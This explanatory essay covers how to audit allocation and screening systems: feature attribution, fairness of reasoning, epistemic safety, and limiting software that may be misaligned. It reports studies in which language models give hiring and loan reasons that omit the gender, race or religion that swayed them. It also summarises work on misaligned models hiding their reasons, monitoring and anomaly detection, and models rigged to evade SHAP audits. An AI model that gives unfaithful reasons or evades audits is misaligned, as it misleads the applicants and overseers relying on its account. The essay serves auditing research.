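| A new place or period | Only if need is distributed differently | No | Only if staff behave differently |

**Accuracy within groups** shows how much of a score's performance comes from telling groups apart, as with the urban and rural figures for poverty maps. Janes and Pepe, in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, combine the within-group results into one adjusted curve, a weighted average that excludes accuracy gained from differences between groups. An average can still hide a group for which the score works badly. CSDA reports that the Allegheny score was more sensitive to the risks facing White children. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) suggests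 that dropout models trained on aggregate data may perform well overall but poorly for particular learners.

The evaluator also has to choose which groups to test, and can use the score's inputs to help decide. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Wisconsin's dropout system used the share of each student's cohort that was non-White, which is a good reason to check the system's accuracy within schools.

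Measuring **accuracy before staff act** requires records of when each score, order and decision was made. It excludes only decisions made after the cut-off. Allegheny's software scores a family when the report arrives, so the score cannot reflect what investigators later find. But the software uses earlier records from child protection and other social services, which contain previous officials' decisions.

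**A second target** can expose a fault in the first, as comparing scores with illness did when the first target was spending. But the second measure may share the limitations of the first, as Coston and colleagues note. Reconviction would be a poor check on re-arrest, since both usually begin with a decision by the police. Hospital records were a better choice in Allegheny because they came from outside the agency.

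If the two targets disagree, that alone does not show which is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted intelligence tests because the scores matched teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement. They could do so because other evidence about the tests had accumulated. An office with two conflicting targets and no other evidence has no such basis for choosing between them.

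**Data from a new place or period** can reveal that a model relies on a coincidence that held where it was built. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions models that predicted hip fractures from the identity of the scanner and collapsed lungs from the presence of a chest drain. Testing at a hospital with different scanners would probably expose the first shortcut but might not expose the second, because doctors elsewhere also treat collapsed lungs with drains. The fault in the hospital spending product also persisted in the manufacturer's much larger set of patients.

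Accuracy can also fall without any fault in the model, because illness may vary less among the new hospital's patients, as wealth does among rural regions. The evaluator therefore needs other evidence to find out why the model does worse there.

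## Examining how the model reached its ranking

The tests in the previous section use only a model's scores. Someone who can also run the model can investigate which inputs produced each score. This is obvious for the two-district score, which has only one input, but many models combine dozens. Researchers examine these models with feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed.

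### Dividing a score among its inputs

One widely used method, integrated gradients, compares an applicant with a baseline, such as an average applicant. It moves from the baseline to the applicant in a straight line, changing all the inputs together in small steps. At each step, it measures how fast the score would change if one input rose slightly. The average of these measurements, multiplied by the applicant's distance from the baseline on that input, is the input's attribution. For a model f, an applicant x and a baseline b, the attribution of input j is

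IG_j(x; b) = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the two scores.

Suppose a lender multiplies an applicant's income by their years in the same job, and an applicant with values of 2 and 3 scores 6. If the baseline applicant has 0 for both inputs, income and employment each get an attribution of 3. If the baseline applicant has 1 for both, income gets 2 and employment gets 3, which add up to 5 because the baseline itself scores 1. Neither division is wrong, because how much income mattered depends on which baseline the lender uses.

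SHAP, another common method, uses a rule from game theory. It reveals a person's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change in the prediction when that input is revealed. These credits are called Shapley values.

### Same decision, different reasoning

Equal approval rates can hide differences in how a model treats two groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give the example of two loan applicants from different groups with nearly identical finances. A model approves both, one mainly because of credit score and income, the other mainly because of employment history and collateral. They classify such pairs in four ways:

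| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Regime A: fully fair | Regime B: hidden bias |
| **Different decision** | Regime C: outcome unfair | Regime D: severely unfair |

"Reasoning" here means only the pattern of attributions. To compare patterns, an auditor needs a counterpart for each applicant. Popoola and Sheppard use a real person from the other racial group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. They don't just change the race on the applicant's record, because the postcode would stay the same and hardly anyone of the other race might live there. They leave postcodes and other likely proxies for race out of the matching. They do not claim that the counterpart shows what would have happened if the applicant had belonged to the other group.

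Both members of a pair also need the same baseline. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the counterpart earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If each is measured against their own group's average, their income attributions are in the ratio 10 to 7, even if the model treats income identically for everyone. If both are measured against the first group's average, the ratio is 10 to 12, which reflects only the $2,000 difference in income. Popoola and Sheppard therefore measure both against the average of people who share the first applicant's group and recorded outcome.

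They then scale each person's list of attributions to length 1, giving g for the applicant and g̃ for the counterpart, and calculate

inconsistency = ‖g − g̃‖ / 2

The result is 0 if the inputs contributed to both people's scores in the same proportions, and 1 if their contributions were exactly opposite. If only income contributed to one person's score and only collateral to the other's, and both raised the score, the result would be 0.71.

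The same measure can serve as a penalty during training. The model then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × (gap in error rates between groups) + λ₂ × (average squared inconsistency)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. Popoola and Sheppard set both to 1. They compared the result with an ordinary neural network and with five methods for equalising error rates. The table shows one of those five, adversarial training, on two datasets. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, whom the researchers grouped by gender. The American mortgage records are from 2024, and the groups are White and non-White applicants.

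| Data and model | AUC | Gap in error rates | Inconsistency | Pairs in Regime B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, ordinary | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 68% |
| German Credit, equalised error rates | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 71% |
| German Credit, both penalties | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 17% |
| Mortgages, ordinary | 0.998 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 51% |
| Mortgages, equalised error rates | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.36 | 53% |
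| Mortgages, both penalties | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.16 | 1% |

(The paper's discussion gives 0.26 instead of 0.16 for the last inconsistency score.) Equalising error rates hardly changed the inconsistency, but a direct penalty on inconsistency reduced it a great deal. Three other methods for equalising outcomes put about 90 per cent of the German pairs in Regime B, partly because they made the decisions agree but not the attributions.

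The penalty may not have made lending fairer. In a separate test on German Credit, the inconsistency penalty alone brought the gap in error rates to exactly 0, with an F1 score (a summary of how many approvals were correct and how many good applicants were approved) of 0.8235. Because 700 of the 1,000 people in this dataset are good risks, a lender who approved everybody would also have an F1 score of 0.8235, along with a gap of 0. The result therefore may not support Popoola and Sheppard's suggestion that consistent reasoning naturally promotes equal outcomes. In the same test, the penalty for unequal error rates increased the gap from 0.26 to 0.35, so the test cannot show what happens to a model's reasoning when its outcomes really are equal.

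The AUC of 0.998 in the mortgage results is remarkably high for predicting lenders' decisions, so some inputs may reflect the decision itself, as clinicians' orders did for the sepsis model.

A high inconsistency score also doesn't prove that a model uses different rules for different groups. Suppose a model adds points for loan size and length of employment, with the same weights for everyone. Relative to the baseline, one applicant gains 4 points for loan size and 3 for employment, while the counterpart gains 4 for loan size but loses 3 for employment. Their inconsistency is 0.6, higher than any average in the table. Such pairs can easily occur in German Credit because Popoola and Sheppard did not match applicants on length of employment.

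Small datasets make it harder to find closely matched people from different groups. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built models that used only inputs with little correlation to the protected attribute, then tested whether similar people in two groups had similar attributions. A score of 1 means no detectable difference. The models scored above 0.9 on eight datasets but only 0.525 on German Credit, where the researchers had to find 100 pairs among 200 people. When they searched all 1,000 people, the same model scored 0.708.

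### Telling groups apart from their explanations

An auditor can also compare groups without matching individuals. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, calculate the Shapley values behind each person's prediction, excluding the protected attribute, and train a second classifier to predict the person's group from them. They then test this "inspector" on new people. An AUC near 0.5 means the inspector predicts group no better than chance. A higher AUC indicates what they call unequal treatment, and the inspector's weights show which inputs are responsible.

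If attributions have the same distribution in both groups, so do the scores, because each score is the sum of its attributions plus a constant. But the scores can have the same distribution even when the attributions do not. Suppose a model adds two inputs, and men average 2 on the first and −2 on the second, while women average −2 and 2. The totals can have the same distribution for both sexes even though the attributions reveal a person's sex. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes such a model as favouring a group on one input and disadvantaging it on another, so that the biases cancel out.

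In simulated data, Mougan and colleagues linked group membership to an input that the model ignored. The inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5, while a classifier trained on the raw inputs gave a false positive. On US census income data, the inspector distinguished racial groups better than a classifier trained only on the model's predictions. Education contributed most to the difference, and hours worked contributed less.

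This standard is strict. In the example of men and women, the model applies one formula to everyone, and the attributions differ because the people differ. The interview score from the two-district example passed Coston's test but would fail this one, because an inspector could identify an applicant's district from the caseworker's judgement with an AUC of 0.82.

### Fair process and fair outcomes can diverge

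Outcome fairness concerns who receives what, while procedural fairness concerns how the decision was reached. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models for each kind of fairness and measured the effect on both. They used one artificial dataset and six real ones, three of which they resampled to make them less equal. They measured procedural fairness with the test of similar attributions that they had used on German Credit, and outcome fairness by the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

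| Average over seven datasets | Ordinary training | Penalty for different attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Similarity of attributions (1 is best) | 0.158 | 0.917 |
| Gap in positive predictions (0 is best) | 0.191 | 0.122 |

The penalty usually improved both kinds of fairness with little loss of accuracy. But in the COMPAS data on reoffending, the gap between the two groups grew from 0.239 to 0.261 even as the similarity rose from 0.619 to 0.982. The model scored similar people in similar ways, but the groups differed in their recorded histories, so it still labelled one group high-risk more often.

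Wang and colleagues then tried three methods designed to reduce the gap in outcomes directly. All three did so substantially, but the attributions remained very different, and on COMPAS and a dataset of law students they became less similar than before. The models had begun to favour the disadvantaged group on the protected attribute, which offset that group's disadvantage on other inputs.

A simpler experiment shows this trade-off more clearly. The researchers manually set the weight a linear model gave to the protected attribute. The attributions were most similar when the weight was zero. The gap in outcomes was smallest when the weight somewhat favoured the disadvantaged group, and it widened again when the weight favoured that group more strongly. When the data already favour one group, a model that does not use group membership leaves that advantage in place.

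The similarity figures need some care because they are p-values, which depend on the number of pairs as well as on how much the attributions differ. With few pairs, the statistical test missed unfairness that Wang and colleagues had deliberately built into some models.

### Consistent use of an irrelevant attribute

None of these methods shows that a model relies on the right inputs. Suppose an auditor compares men and women among the aid agency's applicants. A man and a woman from the north receive the same score for the same reason, their district, which puts them in Regime A, "fully fair". The score is still unrelated to which northerners are in need. A comparison between groups can reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant attribute only if the model uses that attribute differently for each group.

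The matching can also carry over a fault in the target. For the hospital product that predicted spending, an auditor who matched Black and White patients by recorded spending would tend to pair sicker Black patients with healthier White ones, then treat similar attributions as a sign of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge a related problem in lending, where nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

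It is sometimes correct for a model to weigh the same information differently for different groups. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), a study of language models in emergency triage, notes that some symptoms appear differently in men and women, which can make sex highly relevant to diagnosis. A medical model that gave a symptom the same weight for both sexes could then be less accurate for one of them.

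Attributions therefore give an auditor a list of influences, and someone who knows the field must decide which ones are relevant. The list can also be misleading. A lending model that never uses sex but relies heavily on first names may have an attribution of zero for sex. As Mougan and colleagues show, one version of SHAP gives zero to any input the model ignores, while another can give such an input a nonzero attribution if it carries information about one the model uses. So the same model could get a zero or nonzero attribution for sex, depending on the version the auditor uses.

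Developers can also manipulate attributions. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Popoola and Sheppard cite several studies in which concealed discrimination went undetected by SHAP and similar methods. SHAP usually works by giving a model artificial combinations of inputs, so a developer could build a model that recognises these combinations and does not discriminate when given them. They conclude that no explanation calculated after training can certify that a model's process is fair.

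Training a model to produce similar attributions creates a milder version of this problem, since the attributions are only a proxy for how the model works. Popoola and Sheppard judged their trained models by the same measure they used in the penalty. Wang and colleagues' evidence is somewhat stronger because they trained their models with a gradient method and tested them with SHAP.

### The reasons language models give

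A language model that screens job applicants can give reasons for each decision, but an employer who relies on them needs to know whether they match the facts that influenced the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that affected the answer, and unsound if it cites something that had no effect.

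An experiment by Matton and colleagues illustrates how a model's explanations can be incomplete. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else unchanged, it still chose the woman 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited personal traits or skills in more than 80 per cent of trials and never cited gender.

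Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unstated biases in seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model suggest facts that might affect decisions, based on 30 example applications per task. For each fact, they made two versions of every test application, one emphasising it and one reducing or removing it. They counted a fact as an unstated bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

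The hiring test used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. The table shows the unstated effects of gender and race on the interview rate, in percentage points. A range means that several ways of signalling the same trait had an effect. A dash means that the test found no unstated effect, often because the model cited the trait.

| Model | In favour of women | In favour of Black applicants |
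|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, across 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. For one applicant, it called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one version and outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A reader of either explanation alone would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part.

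The effects are small, and about a third of those found across the three tasks have a 95 per cent confidence interval that includes zero. The method may also miss some unstated biases. If a model wrote that gender was "not a factor" but gender changed its decision, Arcuschin and colleagues would count gender as a stated reason. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

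Single examples are weaker evidence because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) shows Claude Sonnet 4 accepting a résumé under one name and rejecting it under another, with plausible but contradictory reasons. The model might have contradicted itself by chance even if the name had stayed the same. *Thought Branches* (2025) deals with this by generating 500 chains of reasoning for each combination of résumé and name, using eight résumés and four names.

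An employer can also test a model's stated reason directly. If the model rejects an applicant for lacking a certificate, the employer can add one to the application and run the model again. Rastogi (2026) tried this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using quiz questions where the "candidates" were possible answers with short profiles. Rastogi asked each model which candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that profile, then added a sentence supplying the missing fact.

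With three small models and four candidates per question, the added fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57, 95 per cent interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not significant in three other models, or in the original three when there were six candidates. In a pilot, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model had called missing. The reasons seem to have had some influence in some models, but an applicant who acted on a reason could easily waste the effort.

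*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, uses a more modest check, comparing a model's stated assessment with the résumé and the model's permissions. This can catch invented qualifications but, as the audit acknowledges, does not establish what happened inside the model. *LIBERTy* (2026) offers a way to test explanation methods. It uses artificial applications generated from a known set of causes, in which gender affects an applicant's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. Researchers can therefore check an explanation against those causes.

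Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. They ask a model for an answer and an explanation, delete every fact not credited in the explanation, and ask again in a fresh conversation. They tested this on factual questions that came with a hint at one of the answers, using only cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. For each fact, they measured how much changing it altered the answers and how often it was credited in explanations. The method raised the correlation between the two from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

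In the nursing example, this method would delete the candidates' genders but keep any irrelevant fact that the explanation cited. It would also keep the name of a women's college on a résumé if the explanation cited the candidate's education, so gender could still affect the choice through a proxy.

There is less evidence about models that rank patients. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* found that models showed much less demographic bias in triage, and sometimes none, when they reasoned step by step. The study measured the models' decisions but did not compare the reasons they wrote with the facts that influenced them.

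### Flagging unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal from the non-profit Alignment Research Center for examining a model's internal activity instead of its explanations. Developers record the internal activity that produces the model's outputs on a set of cases they trust. When the model is in use, they flag any output that seems to come from a different internal process, even if the output looks normal. Experiments have mostly used models with deliberately planted faults, and the method does not seem to have been tried on allocation.

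Looking for anomalies inside the model could be useful if a hospital's model normally relied on signs of illness but occasionally relied on the identity of the scanner. It would be less useful against a proxy that the model uses for everyone. The model uses the district score in the same way for all 200 applicants, including the trusted cases, and continues to do so after the factory reopens in the north. Nothing inside the model changes, so there would be no anomaly to flag.

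## Whether a system that is right by proxy is safe

An office may learn that its score relies on a proxy and still want to keep using it, because most places go to people in need. Whether that is safe depends partly on what "safe" means, and people who disagree about such systems often define it differently.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A system is safe in the weakest sense if it has done no serious harm so far. A stronger sense requires it to work reliably in all the conditions in which the office will use it, including those that have not arisen yet.

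A third meaning of "safe" comes from philosophy and applies to a single belief. Duncan Pritchard calls a belief safe if it is true and could not easily have been false while resting on the same basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Pritchard, Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa as the foremost defenders of the view that knowledge requires safe belief.

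In the two-district example, the district score has a good record until need moves between the districts, making no more mistakes than the interviews. Its reliability in use depends on how likely factories are to open and close while the agency still relies on it. But the beliefs it supports seem unsafe from the start. A caseworker who uses the score to conclude that a northern applicant is in need will be right nine times in ten, but would conclude the same about a neighbour who is not in need.

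### Why a good record is not enough

AI researchers call a system misaligned if its behaviour or aims differ from what people intended. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

Großmann mainly worries that if people decide what a system was supposed to do only after something has gone wrong, they can call almost any harm unintended. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers would have been pleased. But if Transformers later caused severe harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on consequences. Großmann therefore wants people to decide in advance what a system is supposed to do, much as courts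 judge negligence by what was knowable at the time.

The same reasoning applies to good outcomes, which Großmann mentions in only one clause. If the aid agency never states what its score should track, it can count 90 well-placed grants as a success whether the score tracks need or address. If the agency had written down beforehand that the score should distinguish between applicants in the same district, the AUC of 0.50 within each district would have counted as a failure on the first day.

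*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws a further distinction between misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes harm without realising it. For example, software running a power grid might overload a line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practices such as testing to work about as well for these mistakes as for human ones. For misalignment, they also want access controls and monitoring of the kind a company would use against an untrusted employee.

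This distinction is useful for judging allocation systems by testing. A formula that adds points for a northern address does not know anything, so its failures are mistakes, and it cannot behave better during a test than afterwards. Language models are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias learned in training. A model that has learned to favour job applicants with certain names might therefore count as misaligned, even if it does nothing to hide the preference.

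In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explains why a model's reasons matter. Developers can correct bad behaviour in situations they can check, but elsewhere their confidence has to come from the model behaving well for the right reasons. Hubinger says this is easy to ensure when people can directly observe how a model behaves in new situations and inspect its reasons. The misaligned models that researchers had found by then were easy cases because their bad reasons appeared in the text they produced before answering. Hubinger expected more capable models to hide such reasons better.

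Allocation also produces cases that nobody checks, even when the system is a simple formula. An agency may follow up with the households it helps but seldom visits the ones it turns away. As long as all the aid goes north, its staff have no chance to learn that ten southern applicants needed it. The agency's record of good results grows every year but never includes the people the score wrongly excludes.

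### Right by luck

Bertrand Russell described someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. In the version in Lasonen-Aarnio's *Review of Duncan Pritchard's Epistemic Luck*, the clock had stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. It could easily have stopped a few minutes sooner, and the same glance would then have produced a false belief. Pritchard calls this veritic luck, meaning that the belief is true by luck, and holds that it is incompatible with knowledge.

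Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies the idea to software. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, using positive examples from one collection and negative examples from another. The collections differ in how much space appears above the patient's shoulders, and the model learns to use that difference. Its diagnoses may usually be correct, but each one depends partly on how the patient was positioned.

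The stopped clock is an imperfect comparison, because reading clocks is a good method that met with bad luck, while the X-ray model's method itself depends on luck. Vandenburgh therefore adds a second comparison, with a court deciding whether a bus company caused a crash when the only evidence is that the company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. A court that held the company liable on such evidence would usually be right, but the evidence has no direct connection to this crash. The district score is the same kind of evidence about each northern applicant.

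Evaluators can test whether a model relies on a proxy by changing the feature of interest and keeping the background the same. If a model recognises a gull photographed over water, they can replace the gull with a warbler and see whether the answer changes. When researchers combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of infected patients' images, Covid-19 models did worse. In the two-district example, evaluators would change an applicant's need but keep the address. The district score would stay the same, while the caseworkers would revise their judgement nine times in ten.

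The safety condition is harder to apply than these examples suggest, because it depends on what could "easily" have happened. Vandenburgh finds it plausible that something could easily have happened if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. On that reading, the district score and the interviews are equally unsafe, since 10 of every 100 people either selects are not in need. The interviews are safer only if we ask what would have happened had a given applicant's own circumstances been different.

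Nor does a safe answer require good reasons. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant number affects the calculation but never the answer, so the model is always right. An auditor who used feature attribution would have grounds to object to y, but nobody would ever receive a wrong answer because of it.

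In the blog post *Epistemic luck*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related objection to the condition itself. A true belief about something that could not easily have been otherwise is automatically safe, even if the person reached it by luck. Suppose a flood has left every household in a valley homeless. The belief that a particular household there needs shelter is then safe even if an official formed it by tossing a coin. Pritchard has tried to handle such cases by also requiring that the belief come from an ability, but *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that this does not help.

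Good reasons do not guarantee safety either. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid-19 detector that cannot distinguish Covid-19 from SARS, another lung infection. In a hospital where SARS is very rare, its diagnoses are safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, the same model uses the same reasons, but even its correct diagnoses of Covid-19 are unsafe, because the patients who received them could easily have had SARS instead.

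Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, focus on the person using the system. Their example is a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable, and the doctor has evidence that it is. But such systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot check the prediction, and the stakes are high. Schmidt and colleagues argue that, from the doctor's perspective, the doctor's belief in the prediction could easily be false, so the doctor is lucky to be right and does not know whether the cancer will return.

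This argument is broader than Vandenburgh's, because it applies equally to an opaque system that detects real signs of disease and to one that detects the position of the patient's shoulders. It therefore supports giving staff some way to check individual results, but it doesn't help an office choose between two opaque systems.

### The case for judging by results

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this view for medical software in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in trusting its doses, even though nobody can follow its calculations. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the program. Developers compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether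 the results are artefacts of the model, look at how earlier uses turned out, and consult experts.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace this evidence. To explain an opaque program, developers usually build a second one that shows which variables mattered. But a user understands the second program no better than the first, and may believe without justification that the attractive picture it produces is accurate.

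Tests of language models give some support to the view that explanation and performance are separate matters. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave models two engineering tasks. When the models tuned the software that translates programs into machine code, their changes often worked although their explanations were wrong. When they adjusted the settings for training another model, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The rate of successful action was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanation in the first task and 30 points lower in the second.

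The history of medicine also supports the reliabilists. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Evidence about results would have served their patients better than a plausible explanation.

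Insisting on good reasons can also lead to deaths. If an opaque test finds 90 of every 100 cases of a disease and an explainable one finds 80, a hospital that chooses the explainable test misses ten more patients. Some philosophers have called the preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. This matters in practice because an accurate system saves nobody if doctors ignore it, but it does not show that an opaque system's results are unsafe.

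A reliabilist can argue further that if a score gives good results in every condition the office will meet, its bad reasons will never lead to a bad result. On this view, anyone who still objects must be objecting to something other than a lack of safety, such as unfairness.

Durán and Jongsma think that a trustworthy result does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to prevent the infection, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both put safety first, and the prediction supports either decision. A reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), accepts the general distinction between being justified in believing a diagnosis and being justified in acting on it, but warns that the line is not always clear in medicine.

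Vandenburgh's position is closer to reliabilism than it first appears. For a reliabilist, zoo visitors can know that an animal is a zebra even if they couldn't tell it from a mule painted with stripes, because painted mules are rare in zoos. Vandenburgh similarly requires a model to withstand only the changes that can be expected where it is used. Both sides could therefore agree that an allocation system should be reliable under those conditions, but they would still have to settle whether anyone can establish its reliability without knowing what it relies on.

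### What the tests would have to cover

Broad enough tests would have to apply the office's actual cut-off and include crises like those in which the poverty models failed in Uganda and Afghanistan. Some of the necessary evidence does not exist when an office has to decide. Records from before a score was introduced cannot show how applicants will behave once they know what it rewards, just as the hospitals' records could not show how pneumonia patients with asthma would fare without intensive care.

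Even an office that keeps excellent records will find it hard to rule out rare breakdowns. Suppose a score has been in use for ten years without breaking down. If the risk of a breakdown is the same every year and the years are independent, a yearly risk of 26 per cent would still give about a one in twenty chance of ten years without one. To rule out a yearly risk of 5 per cent by the same standard, the office would need 59 years without a breakdown. Scoring 100,000 households a year instead of 1,000 would not change this calculation, because all the households live through the same recession or good harvest.

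An office also cannot test every possible change. Wisconsin's dropout system used more than 40 facts about each student and school. If the link between each fact and graduation can either hold or fail, 40 facts give more than a trillion combinations. Großmann cites a mathematical result that no finite set of observations can in general prove how a system will behave over an unlimited range of inputs. This result describes the worst case, so an office with a simple formula and a narrow task may still be able to test the changes that matter.

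Knowing a system's reasons is useful even to someone who cares only about results, because it helps them identify which changes could make the system fail. Suppose an aid agency's system uses applicants' districts as a proxy for need. An evaluator who sees only the scores might test them on more applicants, a different age group or a different month, and they could pass every time, because nothing would prompt the evaluator to test what happens when need moves between districts. Durán and Jongsma accept a version of this point, since they count information about a program's inner workings as one more sign of its reliability.

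How useful it is to know why a system gets the right results therefore depends on the task. A hospital that confirms thousands of a model's cancer diagnoses by biopsy each year will soon notice a decline in accuracy, whatever the cause. An aid programme that updates its records every five to eight years and never visits rejected households would not, so it has much more need to know what its score relies on.

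### Limiting a system nobody can verify

An office may have to decide whether to use a system before it can establish the system's reasons or its reliability. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) analyse this decision mathematically in *Friend or Foe*. In their model, an organisation must choose whom to treat and knows only what share of each group would benefit. Software could choose better because it can use more information about each person. But the software may be aligned, and try to help as many people as possible, or misaligned, and try to do the opposite.

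Each treated person who benefits counts as 1, each treated person who is harmed counts as −1, and an untreated person counts as 0. The organisation has two safeguards. It can fix how many people in each group the software must select, and it can limit how much the software's information reveals about who would benefit. It judges each arrangement by

value = η × worst case + (1 − η) × best case

where η, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the worst case. In the best case the software is aligned and its information is as useful as the limits allow. In the worst case it is misaligned and its information is as useful as possible for doing harm.

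In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 4/9 of the patients in a group would benefit and η is 5/8, so the organisation is fairly cautious. For 900 patients, of whom 400 would benefit and 500 would be harmed, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Best case | Worst case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited information, no fixed number | 400 | −500 | −162.5 |
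| Unlimited information, 400 treated | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| Unlimited information, 150 treated | 150 | −150 | −37.5 |
| Limited information, 150 treated | 150 | −50 | 25 |

Fixing the number of patients treated prevents misaligned software from treating all 500 patients whom the treatment would harm. Lowering that number then reduces the possible harm and the possible benefit equally. This remains true with unlimited information, so an organisation that gives more than half the weight to the worst case does best to ignore the software.

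In the last row, the exchange improves to three for one. Here the organisation supplies only information that never lets the software select a group of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit. If misaligned software selects 150 patients, at least 50 of them must benefit, so the net harm is at most 50. Aligned software can still find 150 patients who are certain to benefit, because the organisation has not limited the evidence that a patient would benefit.

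If p is the share who would benefit and p is below one half, the best lower limit on a patient's chance of benefiting works out at

1 − √((1 − p) / 2η)

With p = 4/9 and η = 5/8, this gives one third, as in the table. A more cautious organisation would set the limit higher and treat fewer people. When most of a group would benefit, the limits reverse. The sensible default is then to treat everybody and use the software to find the exceptions. The organisation should allow evidence that a patient would be harmed but restrict evidence that a patient would certainly benefit, because misaligned software could use the latter to deny those patients treatment.

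Relying on the software makes most sense in groups where the organisation is least sure what to do. It is worthwhile as long as η is below 1/(2 × max(p, 1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that would benefit. Fudenberg and Liang imagine three age groups of patients in which p is 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, which gives thresholds of 0.90, 0.71 and 0.56. As an organisation becomes more cautious and η rises, it stops using the software first for the group in which only 1/10 would benefit, and last for the group that is almost evenly divided.

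A fixed number of places protects an allocation office less than it seems to. It limits the damage a bad score can do, but it does not improve the balance between possible good and possible damage. An office that uses the software to set how many people qualify, for example by accepting everyone whose predicted need is above one half, loses even that limit. Fudenberg and Liang show that this can never do better than fixing the number in advance.

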